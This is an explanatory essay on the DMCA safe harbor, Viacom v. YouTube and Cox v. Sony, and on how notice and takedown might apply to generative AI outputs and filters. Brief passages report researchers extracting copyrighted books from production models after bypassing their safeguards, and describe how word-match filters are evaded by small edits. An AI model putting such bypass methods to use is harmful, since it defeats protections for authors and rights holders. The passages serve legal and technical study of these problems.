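# The DMCA's notice-and-takedown safe harbor as a model for AI copyright liability

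## How Section 512 works and what Viacom v. YouTube decided

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act protects online services from paying damages for infringing material on their systems if they meet certain conditions. Congress passed it in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Lawyers call this kind of rule a safe harbor. A service that fails to meet the conditions is not automatically liable, because the copyright owner still has to prove infringement. For websites that host user uploads, the best-known condition is notice and takedown, which requires the site to promptly remove infringing material that the copyright owner identifies.

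Lawyers and companies now argue over whether AI developers should have a similar safe harbor, because models that generate text, images and music sometimes produce close copies of existing works. (Whether a developer may copy works to train a model is a separate legal question.) The effect of such a safe harbor would depend largely on details such as how precisely a notice must identify the infringing material and how much a company may know about infringement in general before it has to act. Courts settled many of these details for Section 512 in Viacom v. YouTube, which ran from 2007 to 2014.

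### Who is liable, and for how much

Direct infringement means copying, distributing, displaying, performing or adapting a protected work without permission or a legal exception. People can infringe without bad intent and without knowing it. Secondary liability is responsibility for another person's infringement. Judges developed it case by case, and it can be vicarious or contributory.

Vicarious liability falls on someone who controls the infringement and profits from it. In the textbook example, the owner of a dance hall has to pay if the band plays songs without a license, even if he had no idea what it would play, because the music brings him customers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Report* in 2020 described contributory liability as reaching anyone who knew of infringing activity and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. In Cox v. Sony, the Supreme Court later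 limited it to those who intend the infringement.

Under the damages rules in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, a copyright owner who wins can ask for statutory damages without proving a loss. The court sets an award between $750 and $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was willful, and the minimum drops to $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to suspect infringement. Because awards are counted by work rather than by copy, an infringer who makes a thousand copies of one film owes one award, while a site that hosts ten thousand different films without permission could owe ten thousand awards.

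### The bargain of 1998

Before 1998 an online service could not easily tell which of these rules it would face. In Playboy Enterprises v. Frena (1993), a subscriber uploaded Playboy's photographs to a computer bulletin board, a small forerunner of today's hosting sites. The operator stated that he took them down as soon as he heard about them and watched for more, but the court still held him directly liable. Two years later, in Religious Technology Center v. Netcom, another court refused to hold an internet access provider directly or vicariously liable for a subscriber's posts, but let a claim of contributory infringement go forward. Meanwhile, a Clinton administration working group concluded that the best policy was to hold providers liable. Bills based on its proposals stalled in Congress, largely over this point.

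Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, then supervised three months of negotiations between the major copyright owners and the major internet companies. The committee explained in *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998* (1998) that owners would hesitate to put their works online without protection against mass piracy, and providers would hesitate to invest in the network without knowing their liability. It left the underlying law "in its evolving state" and added safe harbors for common activities. Providers that cooperated in removing infringing material would owe no damages for it, and owners would get fast removal without a lawsuit. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 0.

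Congress created four safe harbors, each for a different function:

- Section 512(a) covers conduits, which merely transmit material between other people.
- Section 512(b) covers caching, the temporary storage of copies to speed up delivery.
- Section 512(c) covers storage "at the direction of a user", which is what a video host or a photo-sharing site does.
- Section 512(d) covers search engines, directories and links.

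A company has to qualify separately for each function, so it may have protection for its search engine but not for its hosting. Conduits don't need a notice-and-takedown system. YouTube relied on the hosting provision, which is also the one people usually have in mind when they describe the DMCA as a model.

### What a host has to do under Section 512(c)

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a company seeking the safe harbor must first be a service provider, which for hosting means any "provider of online services or network access" or an operator of the facilities for them. It must adopt a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tell its users about the policy and reasonably carry it out. Congress did not define a repeat infringer, but the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit has held that repeated allegations can be enough, without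 a court judgment against the user. The provider must also accommodate "standard technical measures", which are tools for identifying or protecting copyrighted works that copyright owners and providers have developed together by broad consensus.

Next, the provider has to name an agent to receive complaints, publish the agent's contact details on its site and register them with the Copyright Office. A copyright owner who finds an infringing upload writes to this agent. A valid notice contains, in substance:

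- a signature of the owner or someone authorized to act for the owner;
- the name of the copyrighted work, or a representative list if there are many works on one site;
- the material to be removed, with enough information for the provider to find it;
- contact details;
- a statement of good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

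The third item matters most. A complaint that a site is full of pirated films does not start the process unless it identifies where they are. A court also cannot count a seriously defective notice as evidence that the provider knew about the infringement. But if the notice identifies the work, the material and the sender, and is defective only in other respects, the provider must try to contact the sender or otherwise help fix the notice before disregarding it.

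When the provider receives a valid notice, it must "expeditiously" remove the material or block access to it. Congress set no fixed deadline, and courts judge speed by the circumstances. The provider must then promptly tell the user. If it does so and follows the rules on restoration, the user cannot sue it for the removal, even if the upload turns out to have been lawful.

A user who objects can send a counter-notice that identifies the removed material, gives the user's name, address and telephone number, and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The user must also declare, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. This is a heavier burden than the copyright owner's, who must swear under penalty of perjury only to having authority to complain. The provider forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business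 days, unless the complainant has sued the user by then. In effect, the provider never has to decide who is right and leaves that question to the courts.

Section 512(f) is meant to deter false takedown notices and counter-notices. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing, or that it was removed by mistake, owes damages and attorneys' fees to those harmed. Courts require that the sender actually knew the statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out, so carelessness is not enough for liability.

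Even without a notice, a host must remove material expeditiously to keep its protection if it has actual knowledge of infringement or is "aware of facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent". Lawyers call the second kind of awareness red-flag knowledge. Regardless of what it knows, a host loses protection if it receives a financial benefit directly attributable to infringing activity that it has the "right and ability to control".

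Under Section 512(m), courts may not make the safe harbor depend on a provider monitoring its service or looking for signs of infringement, except as part of a standard technical measure. A host therefore has to act on infringement it learns about but does not have to search for it. The parties in Viacom v. YouTube argued mostly about how far a company could rely on this rule.

A host that meets all the conditions owes no damages, costs or fees. A court can still issue a narrow injunction, such as an order to block particular material or close a particular account.

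### Viacom sues

Three former PayPal employees, Chad Hurley, Steve Chen and Jawed Karim, founded YouTube in February 2005. Google bought it in November 2006 for $1.65 billion in stock. Viacom, the media company behind MTV, Comedy Central and Paramount Pictures, spent several months collecting the addresses of its material on the site, then sent a single takedown notice covering about 100,000 videos on February 2, 2007. By the next business day, YouTube had removed nearly all of them.

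Viacom sued anyway, on March 13, 2007, for direct and secondary infringement. The English Premier League and a music publisher filed a companion case in May on behalf of other copyright owners. Viacom's claims concerned 63,497 clips, and the companion case concerned another 13,500. By the time the judge ruled, every clip had been removed from the site, mostly because of takedown notices, so any damages would cover only the period before removal.

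If each of Viacom's clips had come from a different work, statutory damages would have ranged from about $47.6 million, at the minimum of $750 per work, to about $9.5 billion, at the maximum of $150,000 for willful infringement. By comparison, Google had paid $1.65 billion for YouTube. The damages figures only illustrate the scale, because damages are awarded per work, so ten clips from one film would earn a single award.

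In *Viacom International, Inc. et al v. Youtube, Inc. et al*, Judge Louis Stanton ruled for YouTube on June 23, 2010, without a trial. He accepted that a jury could find that the company was generally aware of infringing uploads and even "welcomed" them. He held that this did not matter because the law required knowledge of "specific and identifiable infringements of particular individual items", and YouTube had removed each such item when it received notice. He cited the 100,000 videos as proof that the notice system "works efficiently", in a passage quoted in TV Technology's *YouTube wins copyright infringement lawsuit over Viacom*.

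### The 2012 appeal

Viacom appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*, Judge José Cabranes (2012) agreed with most of Stanton's reading of the law but sent the case back because of the evidence.

Some of that evidence was statistical. YouTube employees had surveyed the site and estimated that 75 to 80 percent of all streams contained copyrighted material. According to the companion plaintiffs, Credit Suisse, Google's financial adviser, had estimated that more than 60 percent of the content was "premium" copyrighted material and that only a tenth of this was authorized. (The employees' figure is weaker than it sounds, since copyrighted material can be there with permission. The Credit Suisse figure is harder to explain away.)

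The founders' emails were more pointed. In July 2005 Hurley wrote that the site needed to reject some Bud Light commercials. Chen asked to leave them up another week or two, and Karim reported that he had put all 28 back. In August Hurley worried about a CNN clip of the space shuttle. Chen replied that at worst CNN's lawyers would send a letter a couple of weeks later, and then "we take the video down". Karim was happy to remove it "once we're bigger and better known". In a March 2006 report, Karim listed shows whose episodes and clips were still on the site, including *Family Guy*, *South Park* and *The Daily Show*, and recommended preemptively removing "blatantly illegal" content.

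Viacom argued that a company with this much general knowledge should have to take "commercially reasonable steps" against infringement. Cabranes rejected the argument because the law requires a provider with knowledge of infringement to expeditiously remove "the material", which it can do only if it knows which item to remove. If general awareness were enough to create that duty, it would be unclear what the provider had to do. Both actual knowledge and red-flag knowledge therefore had to concern specific infringements, and the percentages alone could not disqualify YouTube from the safe harbor.

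The plaintiffs reasonably objected that if red-flag knowledge must also be specific, it is no different from actual knowledge. Cabranes answered that actual knowledge is subjective and requires that the provider knew a particular clip infringed. Red-flag knowledge is partly objective, because it asks whether the provider knew facts that would have made the specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person, even if the provider didn't recognize it. An employee who watched an entire network episode on an anonymous account without suspecting infringement might have red-flag knowledge but not actual knowledge.

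Unlike the surveys, the emails referred to particular clips or groups of clips. A reasonable juror could conclude from the emails that YouTube knew of specific infringing clips and left them up. But it was unclear whether any of the clips in the emails were part of the lawsuit, so Cabranes told Stanton to find out.

Cabranes also held that willful blindness can count as knowledge. A person is willfully blind if they are aware of a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoid confirming it. The DMCA does not mention the doctrine, so he saw no reason to think Congress had abolished it. But Section 512(m) limits the doctrine, so a provider's failure to search its site cannot by itself amount to willful blindness. In its 2020 study, the U.S. Copyright Office suggested that the courts' requirement of blindness to specific infringements, and not just to infringement generally,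 may be in tension with what Congress originally intended.

Cabranes concluded that control means "something more" than the ability to remove or block material. His two examples were a company that gave its member websites detailed instructions on layout and content, and one that purposefully induced infringement. He rejected both sides' readings. YouTube argued, and Stanton had agreed, that a provider cannot control an infringement it does not know about. But a provider that knows of a specific infringement and leaves it up has already lost its protection under the knowledge test, so this reading would make the control test redundant. The plaintiffs wanted the ordinary standard of vicarious liability, under which the power to block someone is evidence of control. But the law obliges every host to remove material, so under that standard any host able to comply would lose its protection.

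The last large issue was whether YouTube did more than store videos for its users. It transcoded each upload (converted it to a standard format), played it back on request and displayed links to related videos. These functions copy videos or draw viewers to them, and the plaintiffs called the related-video links a form of promotion. Cabranes held that all three fell within the safe harbor because they were automated and gave people access to what users had stored. He was less sure about YouTube's licensing of videos to other companies. Its staff had hand-picked about 2,000 for Verizon Wireless, which looks much less like something a user directed. He left the point open because none of those videos was in the lawsuit. The Copyright Office has doubts here too, and has written that courts have stretched "storage" in ways Congress probably did not anticipate.

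### The remand and the settlement

Back in the trial court, the judge asked each side to say, clip by clip, what YouTube had known. YouTube listed 63,060 clips and challenged Viacom to show that it had notice of any of them. Viacom conceded that neither side had the evidence to settle this. It argued that YouTube should therefore lose, because a defendant normally has to prove its own defense and YouTube could not prove that it hadn't known about the clips. The judge called this argument "ingenious" but rejected it on April 18, 2013, in *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube, Inc* (Stanton, 2013). He reasoned that Congress had put the burden of identifying infringements on the copyright owner, and that if there was too much material for anyone to say what YouTube knew, this only showed that Congress had chosen wisely.

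He rejected the willful blindness argument in much the same way. Karim's report named shows but not specific clips. Viacom counted more than 450 clips from those shows on YouTube at the time, and YouTube would have had to go through them all to find the ones Karim had seen, which is the kind of search that Section 512(m) excuses. This is a demanding standard. Karim had presumably watched some of the clips and thought them illegal, but his report did not help Viacom because it did not identify which ones.

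Viacom also had evidence that YouTube had chosen which infringement to act on to serve its own interests. The founders had decided to take down whole films and television episodes but leave up music videos, sports and news. YouTube had disabled a feature that let users flag infringement. It had software that could automatically block uploads matching a database of copyrighted works, but used it only for owners who had signed licensing and revenue-sharing deals. Stanton agreed that YouTube had, for business reasons, left Viacom to do much of the searching, but held that the law gave that job to copyright owners. He also held that welcoming infringement did not amount to controlling it, because control required a provider to "influence or participate in the infringement".

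In *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (S.D.N.Y. 2013), Stanton found no such participation. YouTube had not told users what to upload, edited their videos or steered viewers to infringing ones. Its staff had twice featured a clip from the lawsuit on the homepage, but the creators of one had made it available on YouTube themselves, and an agent for the creators of the other had asked YouTube to feature it. The safe harbor also covered YouTube's licensing deals with companies such as Apple and TiVo, because they only let people watch videos from YouTube's system on other devices.

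YouTube won judgment on all the infringement claims, direct as well as secondary. The Senate Judiciary Committee had written in 1998 that the safe harbors cover "direct, vicarious and contributory infringement", and Cabranes confirmed that a host that qualifies is safe from every claim for money. People often describe Section 512 more narrowly, as protection against liability for what users do. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* (2014), for example, discusses how far providers "can be held indirectly liable". The actual limit is that the infringement must happen because a user stored something.

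Viacom appealed again. In March 2014, before the Second Circuit could hear the case, the two companies settled without publishing the terms. The appeals court therefore never reviewed Stanton's second ruling. Because a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, the case's lasting authority comes from Cabranes's 2012 opinion.

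## Whether Section 512 protects AI companies today

An AI company can face three kinds of copyright claims. The developer may infringe by copying works to train a model. The company that runs the model may directly infringe when the model produces a close copy of a work. A user may also infringe with the model's help, and the copyright owner may try to hold the company secondarily liable.

Section 512 almost certainly does not cover training. It may cover material that users upload to an AI service, whether the claim is for direct or secondary infringement. It probably does not cover outputs that reproduce works the model was trained on, although no court has settled this.

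### Copying works to train a model

In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2024), Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann compared the four safe harbors with each stage of building a generative model and concluded that none was likely to apply in most cases. The provisions on transmission, caching and storage concern material that users direct a service to handle, but a developer chooses its own training material before the model has any users.

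The other conditions also fit AI developers poorly. A conduit has to pass material on unmodified and keep it only briefly, but a model is useful because it modifies and combines material, and its developer may keep that material for years. A caching service copies material after one user has requested it and before others do, while training happens before anyone makes a request. The search provision covers links to works, but a training dataset usually contains the works themselves. The hosting provision, Section 512(c), comes closest because it does not require short storage or forbid all modification, but it covers only material stored at a user's direction, and the developer stores the works at its own.

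Lee and colleagues allowed for a few exceptions. Sometimes the user chooses the material, by pasting a copyrighted article into a prompt or uploading works to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose). Some systems also retrieve web pages when they answer a question, and one that links to an infringing page might qualify under the search provision. The provision probably wouldn't protect a system that copies the page into its answer, because that does more than refer the user to the page.

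Henderson, Li and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* that developers might also have a better claim to Section 512 protection when they refine a model on users' ratings or other user data. This argument seems weak for ratings, because someone who rates an answer has not asked the company to store a work.

These were early readings, written before courts had much to say about the question. Developers have since defended training mainly as fair use.

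### When a user supplies the work

An AI company could try to handle its outputs as YouTube handles videos, by filtering out whatever copyright owners report. Henderson and colleagues doubted that this would secure the safe harbor, because a court might not accept that generated content is stored "at the direction of a user". They pointed to Williams-Sonoma v. Amazon, in which Amazon failed to get a claim dismissed after its algorithms had selected copyrighted material for its website, though they noted that the ruling does not bind other courts. A website that only hosts models uploaded by its users would have a better argument, because it neither creates nor selects the content.

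A provider can also lose the safe harbor if its human reviewers apply editorial judgment to what users submit, because the storage then reflects the provider's choice as well as the user's. McGucken v. Shutterstock (2026), in which a photographer sued a stock-image company over pictures that contributors had uploaded, shows this. A company whose own model composes the picture has a weaker claim to protection than one that only chooses among uploads. In March 2026, a Connecticut jury in Post University v. Learneo also rejected the safe harbor for Course Hero, a study site that had put its own branding on uploaded documents and sold access to them.

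Quizlet, a study site with AI features, won in Barkley v. Quizlet. Barkley & Associates sells test-preparation materials for nurse practitioners, and students uploaded some of these materials to Quizlet. The site has more than 60 million users, and its AI tools turn study material into guides, flashcards and practice tests. Quizlet uses models from OpenAI and Google and does not train its own.

On July 14, 2026, a federal court in California ruled for Quizlet without a trial. Direct infringement requires volitional conduct, meaning an act that directly causes the copying. The court attributed that act to the students because they had chosen the material and asked for the guides. The law firm Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026) explains that the court treated the AI as the user's tool even when it produced the output.

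The court added that Section 512(c) would have protected Quizlet even if the company could otherwise be liable. Quizlet had an effective takedown process and had removed 3,881 study sets in response to Barkley's notices. This was an alternative holding by a trial court, so other judges need not follow it, but it suggests that a host can add AI features without giving up the safe harbor.

The reasoning may not extend to a model that reproduces works it was trained on. Barkley's text was on Quizlet because students had put it there, and Quizlet could remove it by deleting their study sets. If someone asks an image model for "Elsa from Frozen" and gets a recognizable picture, the user has supplied only three words. The face, hair and dress came from what the model learned in training, and there is no upload to delete. Lee and colleagues made a similar point about models released for download,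 arguing that when their outputs resemble copyrighted works, most of the information came from the model and not from the prompt.

A developer can argue that the user still chose to request the output. The access provider in Netcom was not directly liable for copies that its system made automatically. A model also responds automatically, so a court could find that the user caused the copy even though the model supplied the content.

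That finding would help in defending against a claim of direct infringement, but it would not be enough to qualify the company for Section 512(c). The company would also have to show that the claim arose from storage at a user's direction, and generating a picture at a user's request is different from storing one.

### Midjourney's claim to the safe harbor

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over its training and outputs, and the court later consolidated the case with a similar one from Warner Bros. In its answer to the first complaint, Midjourney (2025) raised Section 512 as a defense and described its service as a tool that helps create images "only at the direction of its users". That wording closely resembles the language of the hosting safe harbor.

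Midjourney also argued that it could not know whether an image infringed unless the copyright owner notified it and it had information about how someone was using the image. An image of a famous character, for example, might be fan art or social commentary. Midjourney said the studios should have followed its takedown procedure by identifying specific images and their web addresses.

This argument works best for Midjourney's Explore page, a searchable display of images that Midjourney's model has generated for users. Each displayed image can have an address, so a studio can report it and Midjourney can remove it, much as YouTube removes a video. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* disagreed about whether the safe harbor should apply, and one objected, "YouTube didn’t create the work. Midjourney created the work."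 Removing an image also doesn't stop the model from making another one like it, and a studio can't report an image it has never seen.

Some of Midjourney's admissions look bad but may matter less under Section 512. The company admitted that it blocks nudity and certain violent content, can moderate prompts, and has adopted no measures specific to the studios' works. It also received a letter from Disney in December 2024 and did not reply before the lawsuit.

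Under Viacom, however, the power to block material does not by itself disqualify a host. Disney's letter would count as a valid notice only if it identified specific images. But these points help Midjourney only if it persuades the court that its users directed the storage.

The court has not decided that question and has so far dealt mostly with evidence. In June 2026 it refused to make Disney reveal prompts that had not generated material in the complaint, as *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) reports. Such prompts might have shown how much effort a user needs to get a close copy. On September 29 it approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the image and video datasets behind its video model and versions 4 through 8 of its image model.

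### Cox v. Sony

While the Midjourney case was under way, the Supreme Court greatly narrowed contributory infringement in a case against Cox Communications, an internet provider. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox in 2018 because its subscribers were illegally sharing songs through BitTorrent, a system for exchanging files directly between users' computers. Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices and closed only a handful of accounts, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026). Cox could not use the safe harbor for the period in question because the Fourth Circuit had already held that it lacked a reasonable policy for closing repeat infringers' accounts.

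A jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement, found the infringement willful, and awarded $1 billion in statutory damages. The Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online, so it did not profit directly from their infringement. But the court upheld the contributory claim, reasoning that Cox was culpable if it kept serving people it knew would infringe.

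On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that contributory infringement requires intent, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that its service is tailored to infringement.

The two routes come from earlier cases. In 1984 the Court protected Sony's Betamax video recorder because it had lawful uses, such as recording a program to watch later. In 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because Grokster took active steps to encourage infringement, including marketing its software to users of Napster, an earlier service known for music piracy. Cox had not promoted infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses.

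Sony also argued that the DMCA would have no effect if providers had no duty to cut off repeat infringers. Thomas replied that the safe harbors are only defenses. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why a provider would try to qualify for a defense it no longer needs.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised that problem in a separate opinion, which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. She agreed that Cox should win because it had not intended to help its subscribers infringe. But she thought the majority had no good reason to rule out other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She also argued that the decision upset the DMCA's 1998 bargain, since internet providers had little reason to cooperate once they no longer faced "any realistic probability of secondary liability".

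Her objection is strongest for companies like Cox, which only transmit other people's material. Hosts such as YouTube can still face direct and vicarious claims, so they still have some reason to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that Congress could respond by rewriting secondary liability rules or by making some of the DMCA's requirements mandatory.

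Before Cox, Lee and colleagues had advised that once Disney notified an AI image service about an infringing picture of Elsa, the service would have to prevent similar pictures or face contributory liability. After Cox, knowing about the infringement does not by itself make the service liable.

### What Cox leaves open

Cox quickly affected AI litigation. In March 2025 Judge Sidney Stein had allowed the New York Times and other newspapers to claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. The newspapers dropped that claim after Cox. In August 2026 Stein dismissed it permanently against both OpenAI and Microsoft, and refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft (*Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

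A similar claim against Anthropic is now weaker. Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025) reports that music publishers revived the claim in October 2025 by alleging that Anthropic knew people were using its chatbot to produce song lyrics. The publishers would now have to show that Anthropic induced infringement or provided a service tailored to it.

Inducement remains a risk for companies that advertise what their models can copy. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, MiniMax promoted the generator with generated clips of the studios' characters and sponsored tutorials on making such videos. The studios also allege that the outputs often contained details the prompt did not specify (Loeb & Loeb, *Disney Enterprises Inc. v. MiniMax*, 2026). On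 May 22, 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld let the direct and secondary claims proceed. He was deciding only whether the allegations were plausible, so the studios still have to prove them.

Midjourney is trying to distinguish itself from companies like this. In July 2026 it asked the court to reject the studios' contributory infringement claim. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney argued the studios had not alleged that it affirmatively encouraged infringement. The studios replied in August that *Cox* still allows claims over intentional promotion. The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

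Copyright owners can also sue over one part of a larger product by arguing that the part is tailored to infringement. In Nazemian v. NVIDIA, authors alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile, a training dataset that included pirated books. NVIDIA argued that its toolkit for building language models had many lawful uses. In May 2026 the court let the claim proceed because it concerned the scripts rather than the whole toolkit, and the scripts plausibly had no lawful use. The claim is for secondary liability over training, since the customers would be the ones copying the books.

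Courts have not fully agreed on whether ignoring notices still affects liability. In Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter, decided six days after Cox, a photographer alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 takedown notices. The court let his claims proceed and said that Cox, unlike Twitter, had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit reads the ruling as a sign that ignoring specific notices can still support liability. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's rule, because failing to act on a notice neither encourages infringement nor provides a service tailored to it.

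Cox did not change vicarious liability. AI companies often have the necessary control, since they can block prompts, filter outputs, retrain the model or shut down the service. Direct profit is harder to show. The court in Barkley found no direct financial interest because paying users of Quizlet got more use of the AI tools, not access to particular copyrighted material. Midjourney similarly gives premium subscribers more image generations. A studio would have a stronger claim if it could show that customers chose a service because it would produce the studio's characters.

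Cox does not protect a company that makes infringing copies itself. MLex suggested that the decision might have limited relevance to Kadrey v. Meta, for example, because authors in that case challenge Meta's own use of BitTorrent.

For outputs, much therefore depends on whether a court decides that the user or the company makes the copy. If the user does, Cox defeats most contributory claims, whether or not the company has a takedown system. If the company does, Cox does not help it, and it will struggle to show that a user directed it to store the work.

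## What notice and takedown would require of an AI model

Suppose a novelist finds that a chatbot will reproduce a page of her book nearly word for word if someone types in the page's first sentence. She asks the company to take the page down. A website could delete a page that a user had posted, but the chatbot company has no posted page to delete, because the model generates the text again each time someone enters that sentence.

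How likely this is depends on the book and the model. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and measured how much of each book the models reproduced in long, nearly verbatim passages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when the researchers simply asked them to continue the text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 4 percent, but only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

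Harry Potter is an extreme case. The researchers tested eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10 percent or less of the book, though that could still mean 30 pages of a 300-page novel. The four models are also old by now, and their successors may reproduce more text or less.

### What the notice would identify

A copyright owner who sends a Section 512 notice has to tell the host where to find the infringing material. The novelist can't do that, because the page appeared in her private chat. Other users may have the same page in their chat histories, but she can't see those. She could send the company her prompt and the output it produced.

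Lee and colleagues considered the argument that such a notice should cover only that prompt, or even only that exact output. They thought this took the analogy with web hosts too literally. A host retrieves the same file every time, but a model can produce the same page from many different prompts and with small variations, so blocking one prompt would barely help the novelist.

Her notice would therefore have to identify the book and ask the company to prevent outputs that are substantially similar to it. Lee and colleagues expected some owners to submit whole catalogs, as they do with Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploads against owners' files. These owners might never have seen an infringing output. The company would also need a copy or digital fingerprint of each book to compare outputs with.

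Under notice and takedown, an AI company would have to decide how closely its model's future outputs may resemble a copyrighted work, whereas a host can leave the question of infringement to the courts.

It is also unclear when a company should have to act without a notice from the copyright owner. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. Ninety days later, the researchers' method still worked on some of the systems. The researchers were not copyright owners and had not sent a takedown notice. But under a rule like the one in Viacom, a report that a particular model reproduces a particular book looks much more like specific knowledge than general awareness that models memorize things.

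### Who would have to act

Three companies may have had a part in producing the page: a data supplier that put the novel in a dataset, a developer that trained a model on that dataset, and a deployer that built the chatbot. The novelist probably knows only the deployer.

The deployer can act fastest, since it controls the prompts, outputs, stored chats and user accounts, but it may not be able to change a model it rents from someone else. The developer can change the model, at least in the copies it still controls. The data supplier can find the novel in its dataset and delete it, which Lee and colleagues considered much easier than removing a work from a model. Deleting it protects the novelist from future models trained on the cleaned dataset, but doesn't affect existing models or copies of the dataset that others have already downloaded. A workable rule would probably have to make the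 deployer pass her notice on to the developer and the data supplier.

If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves), nobody can fully carry out a takedown, because anyone who downloaded the weights can keep using them. Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded a billion times. Two months later, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) showed that one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized some books so thoroughly that a short prompt could produce nearly the whole text. Meta could publish a corrected model, but it couldn't make anyone switch to it.

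### Deleting, blocking and filtering

The deployer's easiest option is to delete the stored output. This makes sense for a public gallery like Midjourney's Explore page. In the novelist's case, it removes only one copy of her page, and the next user who types in her sentence gets the page again.

The deployer could also block every prompt that names her book, but this would turn away students who want a summary and still miss a prompt that quotes the first sentence without the title. A milder option is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation, telling it not to reproduce copyrighted text.

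An output filter checks the text the model produces, so it works regardless of what the user typed. One version, MemFree, compares the text with a list of protected works as the model writes. If the next word would complete a sequence that appears in a listed work, the software picks the model's next most likely word instead.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, built CoTaEval, the first benchmark for comparing these methods. In some tests, they trained models further on news articles and book chapters so that the models would memorize the text. In others, they put the text in the model's prompt, as a web search tool would. They gave the model the start of a passage and measured how closely it copied the rest. They also tested whether the model could still answer questions about the articles, summarize the books and run at a reasonable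 speed.

No method did well on everything. System prompts and MemFree reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding random noise to the model's choice of words also reduced copying, but the model lost much of its factual knowledge of the listed works. Unlearning had the same problem. Steering the model away from the words a listed text would suggest was effective, but it slowed the model and risked making it less useful.

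These are 2024 results, and newer methods may do better. But the loss of facts will matter under any takedown rule, because copyright does not protect facts. The novelist can object when the chatbot recites her page, but she has no right to stop it from telling people in a sentence or two how the story ends.

### What a 50-word filter would catch

Suppose the deployer blocks any output that contains 50 consecutive words from the novel. This catches a verbatim page, but changing every fiftieth word of a 300-word page gets it past the filter, and 294 of the words are still hers. MemFree has a similar weakness, because replacing a word whenever a match is about to appear can leave a close copy with a few words changed.

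GitHub's Copilot, which suggests computer code, has an optional filter that checks about 150 characters against public code. Lee and colleagues pointed out that a match of 149 characters would pass and could be long enough to raise a copyright problem.

A 50-word filter also misses a close paraphrase or a French translation of the whole book, even though translating a novel normally requires the owner's permission. It can't catch a drawing of the novel's hero either, because a drawing has no words to match.

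Companies can use perceptual hashing for pictures, which reduces an image to a short fingerprint that stays similar if someone resizes or slightly edits it. Social networks already use it to block known images. Lee and colleagues thought AI companies could do the same with outputs, but that this would solve only part of the problem. A new picture of a character may have a completely different fingerprint from every existing one. A deployer could instead have another AI model judge the similarity, which should catch more paraphrases and drawings. But nobody can say exactly how similar an output must be before it is blocked, and each check takes extra computing.

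The same filter blocks some lawful uses. A critic who wants to quote 60 words of the novel in a review probably has a good fair use argument, but the filter compares only the words, regardless of why they are quoted. If the novel opens with a long passage from the King James Bible, the filter will block that passage for everyone unless someone takes it off the list. It may also stop the novelist from using the chatbot to edit her own manuscript. Lowering the limit to 20 words would catch more copying but also block more lawful uses.

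### How a user could contest a block

Section 512's counter-notice, which lets a user get a removed upload restored, is a poor fit for the critic because she has no upload to restore and probably needs the quotation today. If the filter swaps words without warning, she may not know that it has altered the text.

Under a useful procedure, the user would learn which listed work triggered the filter and could explain why she wants the passage. She could also challenge the listing itself, for example because the claimant doesn't own the text or the copyright has expired. A successful challenge would help every user.

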